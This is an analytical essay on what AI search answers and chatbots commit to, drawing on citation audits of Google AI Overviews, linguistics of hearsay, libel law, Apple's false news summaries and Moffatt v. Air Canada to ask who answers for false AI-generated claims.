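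A more recent test found a higher rate of correct answers on a narrower kind of question. At the New York Times's request, the AI company Oumi put difficult factual questions with known answers to Google. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that about 91% of 1,609 AI Overviews gave the right answer in early 2026. Google objected that real users don't ask these questions and that some of the reference answers were wrong. The test also didn't check whether anything in the overview besides the requested fact was true.

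### Whether the cited pages contain the claims

Suppose the hair-loss answer ends with a link to the trial. Readers will take the link to cover the whole sentence, including "usually reversible", and someone who trusts medical trials may believe that part because of it. If the company had placed the link right after "3%", or named the trial in the text as the source of that figure, it would have attributed only the figure to the trial.

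Researchers have tested this commitment more than any other, because they can check it without knowing the truth about the subject. They split answers into single claims and use a language model or a trained classifier to compare each one with the cited text. Besides Oumi's, two large audits of AI Overviews appeared in 2026. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and checked 98,020 claims from the overviews that came back. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected 3,474 usable overviews on health questions over three days in September. The results are far apart:

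| Audit | Questions | Text used for checking | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, about half of them on sport | Full text of all the cited pages | 89% |
| Webb | Difficult factual questions | The passages that the citations pointed to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, many long and complex | The pages cited for the statement | 57%, after correction for an over-strict classifier |

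Some of the spread must come from the questions, but health was also the best category in the trending searches, with about 95% of claims supported. That figure rests on only 74 overviews, and popular health searches are presumably simpler than the questions Agnoli and colleagues used. Even so, much of the difference probably comes from method, because a claim is more likely to count as supported if any cited page can support it than if a single passage must. The 57% is uncertain by about 12 points either way. Xu and colleagues couldn't read social media pages, and estimate that their 11% of unsupported claims would shrink to about 5% under the most generous assumption.

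We can't tell from these figures how often Google's citations fail in general, but in each audit they failed often enough for a reader not to rely on a link they haven't opened. Most of the failures that Xu and colleagues found resemble the "usually reversible" example, in that no cited page mentioned the claim. This happened in 7.0% of cases, while a cited page contradicted the claim in 2.7%. In the remaining failures, the sources conflicted with each other.

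A source can also support a claim only partly, as with "affects about 3% of users". *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations to real papers in three language models' answers to unsolved biomedical questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. In the other 15.9%, it was the wrong paper. A reader who opens the link in a partial case will find the right topic and perhaps the right number, and may not notice that the page doesn't fully support the answer.

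Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between good citations and true answers. Overviews whose statements were better supported did no better against criteria written by physicians, and overviews with no citations scored about the same as the rest. One possible explanation is that the model writes largely from what it learned in training and the system then finds pages to match. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes similar evidence from van Dort and Heuss, who traced what happened inside a model and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the statement had come from the cited passage.

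A false citation is therefore a separate fault, even when the claim is true, because it misleads readers about where they can check it.

### Weighing, omissions and advice

The hair-loss answer takes its number from the trial and leaves out the other two sources. Leaving out the forum post seems right, because one person's hair loss can't show what caused it. The leaflet is harder to dismiss. In European leaflets, "rare" is defined as fewer than one user in a thousand, so the trial's figure is at least twenty times higher, even after subtracting the placebo rate. The leaflet may be out of date, or it may draw on many more patients than the trial did. An answer could reasonably use either source, but this one doesn't tell readers that the sources disagree, which they could have seen from the ranked list.

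Fair weight is hard to audit because the judges must first agree on what would be fair. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got their facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that subtly lent legitimacy to conspiracy theories. Checking each claim separately would miss this kind of failure.

Every summary leaves things out, so completeness needs some limit. A workable test is whether the missing fact would change what a sensible reader concludes. The placebo rate clearly would. Someone who has lost hair on the drug and reads "3% of users" will probably blame the drug, but if 1% of patients lose hair on a placebo, about a third of the cases among people taking the drug have some other cause.

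The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found omissions of this kind in answers about public services. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and rated the answers to 22 of the questions. Many were accurate. But where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models answered as if one nation's rules applied everywhere.

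Agnoli and colleagues tested the overviews on health questions for which physicians had listed what a good answer should include and avoid. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and only 21.6% for completeness. Even for accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content. Another language model did the marking. The completeness score was low partly because the physicians had written their lists with longer answers in mind, but readers see the same short overviews.

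An answer can give advice without containing an instruction. To a patient deciding whether to keep taking the drug, "usually reversible" suggests there is little harm in waiting to see. Another patient may take "yes" as a reason to stop today, which could be dangerous if the drug has to be stopped gradually. The company can't foresee every use of a sentence, but these two uses are obvious when the question is about side effects.

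For 2,065 of the health questions that got an overview, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim. The physicians' list included advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. The overviews did much better on emergencies, recommending care with the right urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, the overview said to keep the child awake, an instruction none of the cited pages contained.

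### How small errors add up

A system can be reliable about each claim and still produce many answers with something wrong in them. Suppose that an answer makes ten independent claims and that each has a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so about four in ten such answers contain at least one false claim. For 95% of the answers to be entirely true, each claim would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

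In practice, errors are rarely independent. A system that misreads a page may get three claims wrong in one answer and none in the next. If each of ten claims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is between 50% and 95%, however the errors are distributed. It is 95% if one error always means all ten claims are wrong, and 50% if no answer contains more than one error.

The audit by Xu and colleagues measured whether the claims in real overviews were supported, not whether they were true. It found support for 89% of claims, and the average overview contained about 13. If each claim's support were independent of the others, about 22% of overviews (0.89¹³) would be fully supported. The actual share was 41.9%. Part of the gap arises because overviews vary in length and short ones are more likely to be fully supported. The rest suggests that unsupported claims cluster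 in the same overviews. Still, more than half of overviews had at least one claim for which the checker could not find support.

Likewise, the chance that all ten pages in a ranked list are true is much lower than the chance that any given page is. But nobody is committed to all ten being true. A reader who finds a mistake on the third page has a new reason to doubt that page's author, but not the other nine pages.

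### Is a careful summary only a more convenient list?

A search company might object that most of this describes bad summaries, and that a careful summary reports what the pages contain, links to them, and saves the reader from opening three tabs. For the hair-loss question, a careful summary might read: "In one trial, 3% of patients on the drug lost hair, against 1% on placebo. The leaflet lists hair loss as rare, and one forum user reports it."

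This answer is much better, and it drops some commitments. It doesn't claim that the drug causes hair loss, mention recovery, or try to hide that the sources differ. If the leaflet is wrong, the mistake is the manufacturer's, at least initially.

But some commitments remain, because the answer still presents a selection of facts as a reply to a question, and readers will assume that these are the facts that matter. If the trial lasted only six weeks, too short for most hair loss to show, a person who opened the trial report might well notice, but a person who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect it. Searchers given a list know that they haven't read the pages yet, while many who read a summary feel they have what they came for. In a randomised field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

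The summary is convenient because of these commitments. Someone with only the list has to read the pages, notice that they conflict and decide which to believe. The summary is quicker because the system has done some of that work, and the reader is trusting that it was done properly.

Critics of direct answers made a similar point before AI Overviews existed. In 2020, Martin Potthast and colleagues described a "dilemma of the direct answer", in which users must choose between convenience and diligence. After Google researchers proposed letting language models answer queries directly, Chirag Shah and Emily Bender argued in 2022 that this would deprive people of the chance to compare sources, judge them and find things they hadn't thought to ask about. Systematic checks of citations followed soon after. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) treats a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues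 as the founding audit, and notes that the study already showed a gap between how well supported an answer looks and how well supported it is.

Written answers have another advantage, which these critics gave less attention to and which also depends on their being more than a list. In 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, took 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and passed them on uncritically less often than the search engines did, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes one question, about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery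 in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. A chatbot can reply that Ukraine did not do it. A search engine that only lists pages can't correct the searcher in its own words, so the searcher is corrected only if they open a page that does so.

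## Whether naming a source passes the responsibility on

The more careful hair-loss answer named the package leaflet as its source, which seemed to pass responsibility for the word "rare" on to the manufacturer. People often do the same when they repeat gossip or medical advice. How well this shifts responsibility depends on the wording, what the listener asked, and whether the source actually made the claim.

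### Five ways to bring in someone else's claim

Suppose a dermatologist, Dr Novak, has written on a clinic's website: "In most of my patients the hair grew back within six months." A company whose AI system draws on that page could present the claim in any of these forms:

| Form | Wording | What the company still answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct quotation | Dr Novak writes: "In most of my patients the hair grew back within six months." | That Dr Novak wrote these words, and that they meant the same in their original place |
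| Indirect report | Dr Novak says that most patients' hair grows back within six months. | That this is a fair paraphrase |
| "According to" | According to Dr Novak, hair usually grows back within six months. | That Dr Novak seriously made this claim |
| Bare citation | Hair usually grows back within six months (with a link to the clinic's page). | That hair does usually grow back, and that the page supports this |
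| General disclaimer | Hair usually grows back within six months (with a notice that AI can make mistakes). | That hair does usually grow back |

The indirect report and the version with "according to" both contain a mistake. Dr Novak's claim was about "my patients", and the company extended it to patients in general. The company alone is responsible for that change. A direct quotation would have kept Dr Novak's words, although a badly cut quotation can mislead too, as the snippet about bleach did. Paraphrase makes such changes harder to spot because readers can't tell which words came from the source.

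A writer who uses "says that" or "according to" can still disagree with the source. For example, "According to Dr Novak the hair grows back, but it often doesn't" is coherent, but it would be a contradiction without "According to Dr Novak".

A citation alone doesn't pass responsibility for a claim to its source. A historian who states a date and adds a footnote vouches for the date and shows where it came from. In Marsili's terms, the footnote helps the historian meet the duty to give reasons, because readers can see the evidence without having to ask for it. But the historian is just as open to blame if the date is wrong, having chosen to state it outright rather than write "according to the parish register".

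A general disclaimer passes on even less responsibility than naming a source does, because it identifies nobody else who might be answerable and doesn't show which sentence to doubt. An author who admits in the preface that the book must contain mistakes still asserts every sentence in it. Disclaimers can matter in court, and in 2025 a Georgia judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings when ruling for the company in a libel case. They can also make sensible readers check more. But a reader who acts on a false sentence about hair loss can still complain about it.

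### When a report serves as an answer

The first three forms seem to make the company answerable only for what Dr Novak said. But the friend who replied "Jenny said that it opens at five" also implied that the restaurant does open at five. The linguist Simons explained how such replies imply this in *Observations on Embedding Verbs, Evidentiality, and Presupposition* (2007).

In one of Simons's examples, someone asks "Who was Louise with last night?" and hears "Henry said that she was with Bill." Simons defines the main point of a remark as the proposition that makes it relevant, which here is that Louise was with Bill, even though Henry is the grammatical subject. "Henry said" only indicates where the information came from and how reliable it might be. If the question had been "What is bothering Henry?", the reply "He thinks that Louise was with Bill last night" would have been about Henry.

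On Simons's account, the words mean the same in both conversations, and the listener works out the rest by the kind of inference Grice described. The listener expects an answer and so concludes that the speaker is offering Henry's claim as one. The listener also notices that the speaker didn't just say that Louise was with Bill, and infers that the speaker lacked the evidence to say so.

Simons therefore argues that the speaker does not assert that Louise was with Bill, although an earlier linguist, Joan Hooper, had classed such clauses as assertions. Simons's evidence is how people can object. Suppose someone asks why Louise has stopped coming to meetings, and the speaker replies, "Henry thinks that she's left town." Someone who answers "But she hasn't, I saw her yesterday" rejects the explanation without denying anything the speaker said. To deny what the speaker said, they would have to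 answer "No he doesn't."

The effect of a sentence about Dr Novak therefore depends on the question it answers. It only relays Dr Novak's opinion if the question was "What does Dr Novak think about hair loss?", but if a patient asked "Will my hair grow back?", it offers an answer without asserting it. Most people who type a medical question into a search engine want to know about their own case, so a system that attributes every claim still gives them answers to rely on.

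Replying with someone's claim also implies that the person is worth listening to on the subject. Simons finds "Henry dreamt that she was with Bill" an odd reply because dreams are poor evidence, though it would be fine if Henry had a reputation as a seer. "A Reddit user says that glue helps" would have correctly named the source of the pizza tip but still implied that the user knew something about cooking.

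Some verbs make the speaker responsible for a claim even when it is attributed to someone else. A speaker who says "Henry discovered that she had a job interview at Princeton" is committed to the claim that she had one, because people can only discover what is true. Simons gives "learned", "found out" and "realized" as further examples. Writing "Dr Novak has shown that the hair grows back" instead of "Dr Novak says" likewise commits the writer to the claim. Language models, like journalists, can easily slip between the two for the sake of variety.

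### A grammatical marker for hearsay

Cuzco Quechua, a language of the Peruvian Andes, has endings that show what kind of evidence a speaker has. The ending =si shows that the speaker is relying on someone else's report. Faller (2019), in *The discourse commitments of illocutionary reportatives*, quotes a speaker who uses it to say "They left me money (I was told)" and then adds that they didn't leave a single sol, the Peruvian currency. Quechua speakers hear no contradiction. Faller concludes that the first sentence presents a claim for consideration without asserting it.

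Faller explains this with Goffman's roles. The speaker of a plain statement is by default its principal, the person committed to it, but the ending =si requires the principal to be someone else. In one example, a girl has been missing for three days when a messenger arrives and says, with =si, that she is with her father. The father sent the message, so he is the principal. The messenger's words don't show whether the messenger believes it.

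Yet people also use =si to answer questions. In a radio programme, one speaker asked where a child was, another replied "He is in San Salvador (I was told)", and the conversation moved on as if that settled it. Faller explains this with the linguist Marilyn Walker's Collaborative Principle, under which speakers must signal a disagreement as soon as they notice it. Someone who reports another person's claim without objecting therefore seems to accept it.

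The speaker then still takes on a commitment, but a weaker one that depends on the other person's word. In Faller's example, Pablo wants to borrow a tractor, and Marya tells him, with =si, that Juan has one. Pablo goes to Juan, finds that there is no tractor, and accuses Marya of lying. She can defend herself by saying that she was told this too. That defence would have failed if she had used the ending for the best possible evidence. It should also fail if she knew that her informant was lying and kept quiet about it.

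Linguists disagree about how the ending works. Faller (2024), in *The interrogative flip with illocutionary evidentials*, again treats it as changing the act the speaker performs, while van Elswyk, in *Expressing belief with evidentials*, argues for explaining it through the sentence's meaning.

English has "reportedly", "allegedly" and "I hear", which work roughly like =si. The main difference is that English speakers can leave them out. According to Faller, a speaker of Cuzco Quechua who has only hearsay evidence must use the ending, however sure they feel. An English speaker in Marya's position can say "Juan has a tractor". But if she does, she can't excuse herself later by revealing that it was hearsay, as she could if she had said "Juan has a tractor, I hear".

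A bare citation seems closer to a flat statement than to a report of what someone else said. An AI system that answers from news pages it has just retrieved would presumably need =si, the marker for reported information, in most of its sentences if it wrote in Cuzco Quechua. In English, it can write the whole answer without using "reportedly".

### How much blame "somebody told me" removes

Two sets of experiments measured how ordinary listeners treat such phrases. In the first experiment of *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* (Mahr and Csibra, 2021), 427 people read four short stories in which two speakers contradicted each other. In one, the reader has missed a basketball game and asks two brothers about it. David says the Lakers beat the Celtics 105 to 92, and Carl says the Lakers won by two points. Each speaker either made a plain statement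 or began with "I saw that" or "Somebody told me that". Participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they believed each speaker. They then learned that both speakers were wrong (in this story, the Celtics had won) and rated how much they blamed each one for misleading them.

| Opening words, compared with a plain statement | Change in belief | Change in blame |
|---|---|---|
| "Somebody told me that" | −1.73 | −1.54 |
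| "I saw that" | +0.25 | +0.23 |

The effect of "Somebody told me that" is large for a scale with only five points between its ends. The design may have exaggerated it, because participants saw the hearsay next to a rival's plain statement and could compare the two. The source was also an anonymous "somebody". Mahr and Csibra point out that a specific source can be better than first-hand experience, as when a doctor knows more about the cause of a patient's symptoms than the patient does. Naming a respected doctor might therefore reduce blame without reducing belief, which would benefit a company, but this experiment didn't test that. People passing on rumours seem to choose their sources in a similar way. Mahr and Csibra cite a study by Altay and colleagues in which people tended to credit rumours to "a friend of a friend", who is close enough to be believable but too distant to check.

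Adding "I saw that" to a statement made little difference, apparently because people already assumed the speaker had seen the event. In a second experiment, 183 participants tried to recall how each statement had opened. When they misremembered a plain statement, they recalled it as beginning with "I saw that" 86% of the time on average. The statements described everyday events that the speakers could have witnessed. If readers make the same assumption about a language model's plain statements, they overestimate its evidence, because the model has witnessed nothing.

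People can reflect when they rate blame, and they may give the answer that sounds fair. In *The Effect of Hearsay on Speaker Commitment*, Yates, van Tiel and colleagues (2026) instead recorded activity in the muscle used to frown, which responds when people see someone break a norm. The 57 Dutch speakers in the analysis read about people who contradicted themselves, as in "Jack is a bachelor. But he is married." In other versions, the person began with "I heard that Jack is a bachelor" or "Jack is a bachelor, I heard". A control version contained no contradiction.

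Activity in the frowning muscle averaged 134.4% of its resting level when a speaker contradicted a plain statement, and 111.2% in the control. When the statement included "I heard", it averaged about 128%, wherever the phrase came in the sentence. Hearsay therefore removed only about a quarter of the extra frowning. That fraction is rough, because the gap of 6.1 percentage points between hearsay and plain statements had a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 11.8, and nobody knows whether perceived commitment rises in proportion to frowning.

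Yates and colleagues conclude that "I heard" lowers a speaker's commitment without removing it. They take this as evidence against the view, which Faller holds of =si, that such a speaker merely presents the claim. But Faller also holds that a speaker who doesn't object at once comes to share the commitment. In this experiment the first statement stayed on the screen for four seconds before the contradiction appeared, so some readers may already have assumed that the speaker agreed with the statement.

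### Repeating a libel

Judges in libel cases give a speaker much less credit for naming a source. Under the repetition rule, a person who repeats a defamatory claim is liable as if they had made it themselves. In *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964), Lord Devlin explained in the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, that a prefix such as "I have been told that" doesn't protect the speaker from liability. A newspaper that prints a rumour and relies on truth as its defence must prove that the rumour was true, not just that it was going around. American law starts from the same rule.

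This doesn't show that repeating a claim amounts to asserting it. Libel law protects reputations, and a rumour of theft can ruin a shopkeeper even if the newspaper that prints it takes no view on whether it's true. Without the rule, anyone could safely spread a smear by starting with "people are saying". Simons's analysis also helps explain the rule, since readers of "A neighbour says that Jones is a thief" will mostly be thinking about Jones.

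In *Crookes v. Newton*, most of the Canadian judges held that a bare link to a libel doesn't publish it. A system that instead writes "A former employee says that Jones stole from the till" repeats the libel, which is slightly perverse because it also gives the reader more honest information about where the claim came from. In the United States, the outcome would also depend on Section 230.

A federal appeals court in New York recognised an exception to the repetition rule, called neutral reportage, in *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977). A publication of the society, a bird conservation group, had accused scientists who defended the pesticide DDT of being paid to lie. The *New York Times* reported the accusation, named five scientists and included their side. The court held that the First Amendment protects accurate and disinterested reporting of serious charges that a responsible,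 prominent organisation makes against public figures, even if the reporter privately doubts the charges. It reasoned that such charges are newsworthy because of who makes them. A journalist who endorses or distorts the charges loses the protection.

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania rejected the exception in 2004, and the US Supreme Court has never adopted it. In England and Wales, the public-interest defence in the Defamation Act 2013 includes a similar provision. If the publisher gave an accurate and impartial account of a dispute to which the claimant was a party, the court must disregard the publisher's failure to check whether the allegation was true.

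Neutral reportage seems to fit a report that answers "What are these people accusing each other of?" It fits badly when someone asks "Did Jones steal from the till?" and a system replies with what a former employee said, because the question is about the theft and the employee's statement serves as evidence for it.

### Headlines the BBC never wrote

In the examples so far, the named source had made the claim. In December 2024, Apple attributed a claim to the BBC that the BBC had never made. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that had reached British iPhones that week, grouped an app's notifications and summarised them. One summary, under the name BBC News, began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The rest of the notification accurately summarised stories about Syria and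 South Korea. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* also describes a November notification that read "Netanyahu arrested" under the name of the *New York Times*, which had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister.

A later mistake separates two faults that usually occur together: getting the facts wrong and misstating what the source reported. Hours before the world darts championship final in early January, Apple's summary of BBC alerts said that Luke Littler had won. Littler did win that evening, which made the claim about darts true, but the BBC still hadn't reported it when Apple's summary implied that it had.

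In Goffman's terms, Apple was the animator, its language model was the author, and the notification presented the BBC as the principal. Daring Fireball's *Apple Claims It Will Soon ‘Further Clarify’ Which Notifications Are AI-Generated Summaries* (2025) argues that it was reasonable for readers to take such a summary for the BBC's own report. Apple marked summaries with a small icon, but most users didn't know to look for it. Apple also labelled all of Apple Intelligence "beta", meaning unfinished, but played this down in its advertisements. Daring Fireball found the summaries very useful and their errors rare, and dismissed calls to withdraw them. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders had made such a call, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024).

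Apple at first declined to comment. On 6 January 2025 it promised an update to "further clarify when the text being displayed is summarization provided by Apple Intelligence", in a statement quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025). Later that month it suspended the summaries for news apps and said it was working on improvements, according to BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* describes the test version of the new software, which put the remaining summaries in italics, warned that they might contain mistakes and let users turn them off from the lock screen.

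With the promised label, "summarised by Apple Intelligence", readers would have known that the BBC didn't choose the phrase "shoots himself". But they would still have concluded that the BBC had reported something to that effect, so the label would have replaced an apparent quotation with an indirect report that was also false. The warning about mistakes gives readers a reason to open the story before believing the summary, but it doesn't withdraw the claim about what the BBC reported. Of Apple's measures, only the suspension stopped new false reports about what news organisations had said.

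### When the responsibility moves

Marya could defend herself over the tractor because somebody had told her about it, but Apple had no such defence because nobody at the BBC had said that Mangione shot himself. A false attribution therefore doesn't make the speaker any less committed to the claim, and it adds a second wrong. Readers believe the false claim more readily because they trust the BBC, and the BBC appears to hold a position it never took. Surveys suggest that many readers also hold the named outlet partly responsible for such errors. Perplexity wronged the Georgian broadcaster in the same way with its answer about Elon Musk.

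If the source did make the claim, attribution lowers the speaker's commitment as long as the wording makes clear that the claim is the source's. "Dr Novak says" makes this clear, but a link after a flat statement doesn't. The speaker still has a duty to report Dr Novak fairly and to have some reason for choosing that source. The experiments suggest that listeners also still hold the speaker to the claim itself, though to a lesser degree.

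Correctly naming a source does not pass on responsibility when the speaker has strong evidence against the claim. Suppose the system has also retrieved a large trial in which most patients' hair did not grow back, and it still answers the worried patient with "Dr Novak says that it usually does". The reply may report Dr Novak accurately, but it offers the patient an answer that the trial contradicts, and by Walker's principle it should have mentioned the disagreement at once. A person who did this could fairly be blamed for misleading the patient, much as Marya could if she had known that there was no tractor. A search company is in this position more often than most speakers, because its system usually retrieves several pages before it answers.

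## Who makes the assertion: the model, the company or no one

When a person tells you something false, you know whom to blame. Suppose instead that a patient keeps taking a drug because a search engine's written answer called the hair loss "usually reversible", and her hair doesn't grow back. It is less obvious who owes her an explanation. The search company displayed the sentence and its language model composed it, but philosophers disagree about whether the sentence had a principal, meaning someone committed to what it says. Most have focused on whether a machine can assert anything. That doesn't settle who owes the patient an explanation, because the company might have to answer for the sentence even if the model can't assert anything.

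A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided a similar complaint in 2024, against an airline.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply was wrong, and the words "bereavement fares" in it linked to a page on the same website where the airline ruled out the discount for completed trips.

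Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee put the reduced fare at about $380 each way. No evidence shows that the employee mentioned applying for it after travel. Moffatt paid $794.98 to fly out and $845.38 to fly back, and applied for the discount on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund, and Moffatt claimed $880.

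Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reason. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That wording is Rivers's, and the airline may have meant something narrower. Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

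Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that the airline hadn't explained why its page on bereavement travel was "inherently more trustworthy" than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline relied on its contract terms too, but didn't supply them. Rivers found it liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

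The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, carries limited weight. In a message to a legal mailing list, Hedley (2024) called it low-level and thought the analysis rather superficial. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. Liability also depended on carelessness, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might not have had to pay for the same false sentence, even though people who assert something false are answerable for it however careful they were.

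Rivers's remark about checking one part of a website against another doesn't cover most links in a written search answer, because they lead to other people's websites. But a reader given a plain answer has no more reason than Moffatt did to suspect that the linked page contradicts it.

### Speaking on someone else's behalf

Rivers treated the chatbot's words as the airline's. Some philosophers reach a similar result by treating machines as proxies. Philip Nickel, who proposed this in 2013, compares a machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy a bag of flour. The girl does the talking, but her father makes the request and is responsible for it. In a passage that Löhr quotes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Nickel wrote that responsibility for artificial speech lies "either with persons or companies, or with nobody at all".

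Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, turn the idea into an argument, which in simplified form runs:

1. A proxy who speaks within the scope of a principal's commitments performs speech acts (acts such as asserting, warning and promising) on the principal's behalf.
2. A machine could be such a proxy.
3. So a machine could assert things on a principal's behalf.

To support the first premise, they imagine a clerk in Missouri's revenue department who writes to tell a taxpayer that she owes another $198. Many philosophers, following Grice, think that someone who asserts something must intend the audience to form a belief partly by recognising that intention. The clerk may have no such intention, but the letter still tells the taxpayer what she owes, because the state has authorised the clerk to write it.

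To support the second premise, Green and Michel imagine police robots that patrol a German motorway, question speeding drivers, and choose between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. The robots would have beliefs and objectives in a modest sense that doesn't require consciousness. Green and Michel claim only that such robots are technologically possible, and in 2022 they knew of none in existence.

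Williams and Bayne (2024) object in *Chatting with Bots* that a general-purpose chatbot has no clear principal, meaning a person or organization on whose behalf it speaks. A police department vouches for what its robots tell drivers about speeding, but perhaps nobody at a search company has a view on whether hair grows back after a particular drug, and nobody there reads the chatbot's answer before the patient does.

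Defenders of the proxy view can reply that principals often back sentences they have never seen. The head of Missouri's revenue department doesn't read every letter a clerk sends, but the clerk still speaks for the department because it gave the clerk the job of writing to taxpayers in its name. An airline that puts a support chatbot on its website has done much the same, and so, arguably, has a search company that shows a written answer under its own brand. German courts ask a related question when they consider whether a company has adopted someone else's content as its own. If this reply is right, the company becomes answerable on every subject people ask about, a responsibility it may never have meant to accept.

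The first premise also needs care, because Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the airline's own policy. If a proxy speaks for its principal only when it repeats what the principal already holds, the airline didn't tell Moffatt what its chatbot told him. The proxy view would then not cover false answers, which are the ones that lead people to ask for an explanation. Green and Michel can't intend this, since they hold that a clerk who falsified the figures would have lied on Missouri's behalf. A proxy must therefore speak for its principal on a range of subjects, even when it gets them wrong. On this reading, the airline owed Moffatt an explanation, and the search company owes the patient one if it has given its system the job of answering medical questions.

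### What an asserter must have to lose

Even if a company can assert something through a model, the model might also make assertions itself. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that current models do not. Their argument depends on how developers train a model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, developers adjust it towards particular goals, such as correct answers or "groundedness", which roughly means keeping to what the evidence supports.

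1. An entity can assert only if its outputs have descriptive functions, meaning that they serve to describe how things are, and the agents it interacts with can sanction it.
2. The outputs of a model that has only had pre-training lack descriptive functions.
3. The outputs of a model fine-tuned for groundedness or correctness may have them, but nobody can sanction the model.
4. So neither kind of model can assert.

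As Williams and Bayne describe Butlin and Viebahn's account, correcting a speaker is not enough to sanction them. People must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and fine-tuning on human ratings may make some models sensitive to those judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn think a bad reputation does a model no harm, because models have no interests.

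They give the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints it cleans and recalibrates itself, so it responds to a loss of credibility, but nobody would say that the complaints had punished it. To have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings. They find little reason to think that systems such as Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow met either condition. Those chatbots are now very old, but the argument would also apply to a far more accurate model, because accuracy alone does not give a model interests.

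One might object that an anonymous poster whom nobody will ever find still makes assertions. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that the poster, unlike a model, at least has interests that a bad reputation could damage.

A search company does have such interests, because it loses users when its answers get a bad reputation, and it can change the model in response. If the company is the speaker and the model is its instrument, the company meets all the conditions for sanction. Butlin and Viebahn themselves discuss people using AI systems to generate proxy assertions.

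On this view, the model owes the patient nothing. If she complains, it can generate an apology and a list of reasons, but it has no standing to lose if the reasons are bad. To hold someone responsible, she would have to look for a person or company that had used the model to speak on their behalf.

### Assertion by degrees

Williams and Bayne think that this draws the line too sharply. When someone asks a toddler what she did today and she answers "zoo!", it's hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may only half understand the word, and nobody would hold her to it as they would an adult. Williams and Bayne call such a speaker a proto-asserter, and argue that chatbots are proto-asserters too:

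1. Assertion draws on several capacities, including understanding, belief, intention, some sense of what the audience knows, and responsiveness to norms.
2. A speaker can have these capacities partly, as young children do.
3. Chatbots built on language models have several of them partly.
4. So these chatbots are proto-asserters, somewhere between an answerphone and an adult.

Some of the evidence for the third premise is behavioural. Chatbots defend their claims, explain them, and withdraw them when users object. Other evidence comes from inside the models. Williams and Bayne cite Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity in two of Meta's LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Having such patterns is at least somewhat like having beliefs.

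The evidence was weakest for reasoning about other people's minds, which detailed studies up to 2024 found to be brittle. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) goes further and argues that models can't perform any speech acts, because they can't understand causes and therefore can't understand minds. Williams and Bayne would reply that proto-assertion can't require a full grasp of other minds, since children under three make proto-assertions and arguably lack that grasp too.

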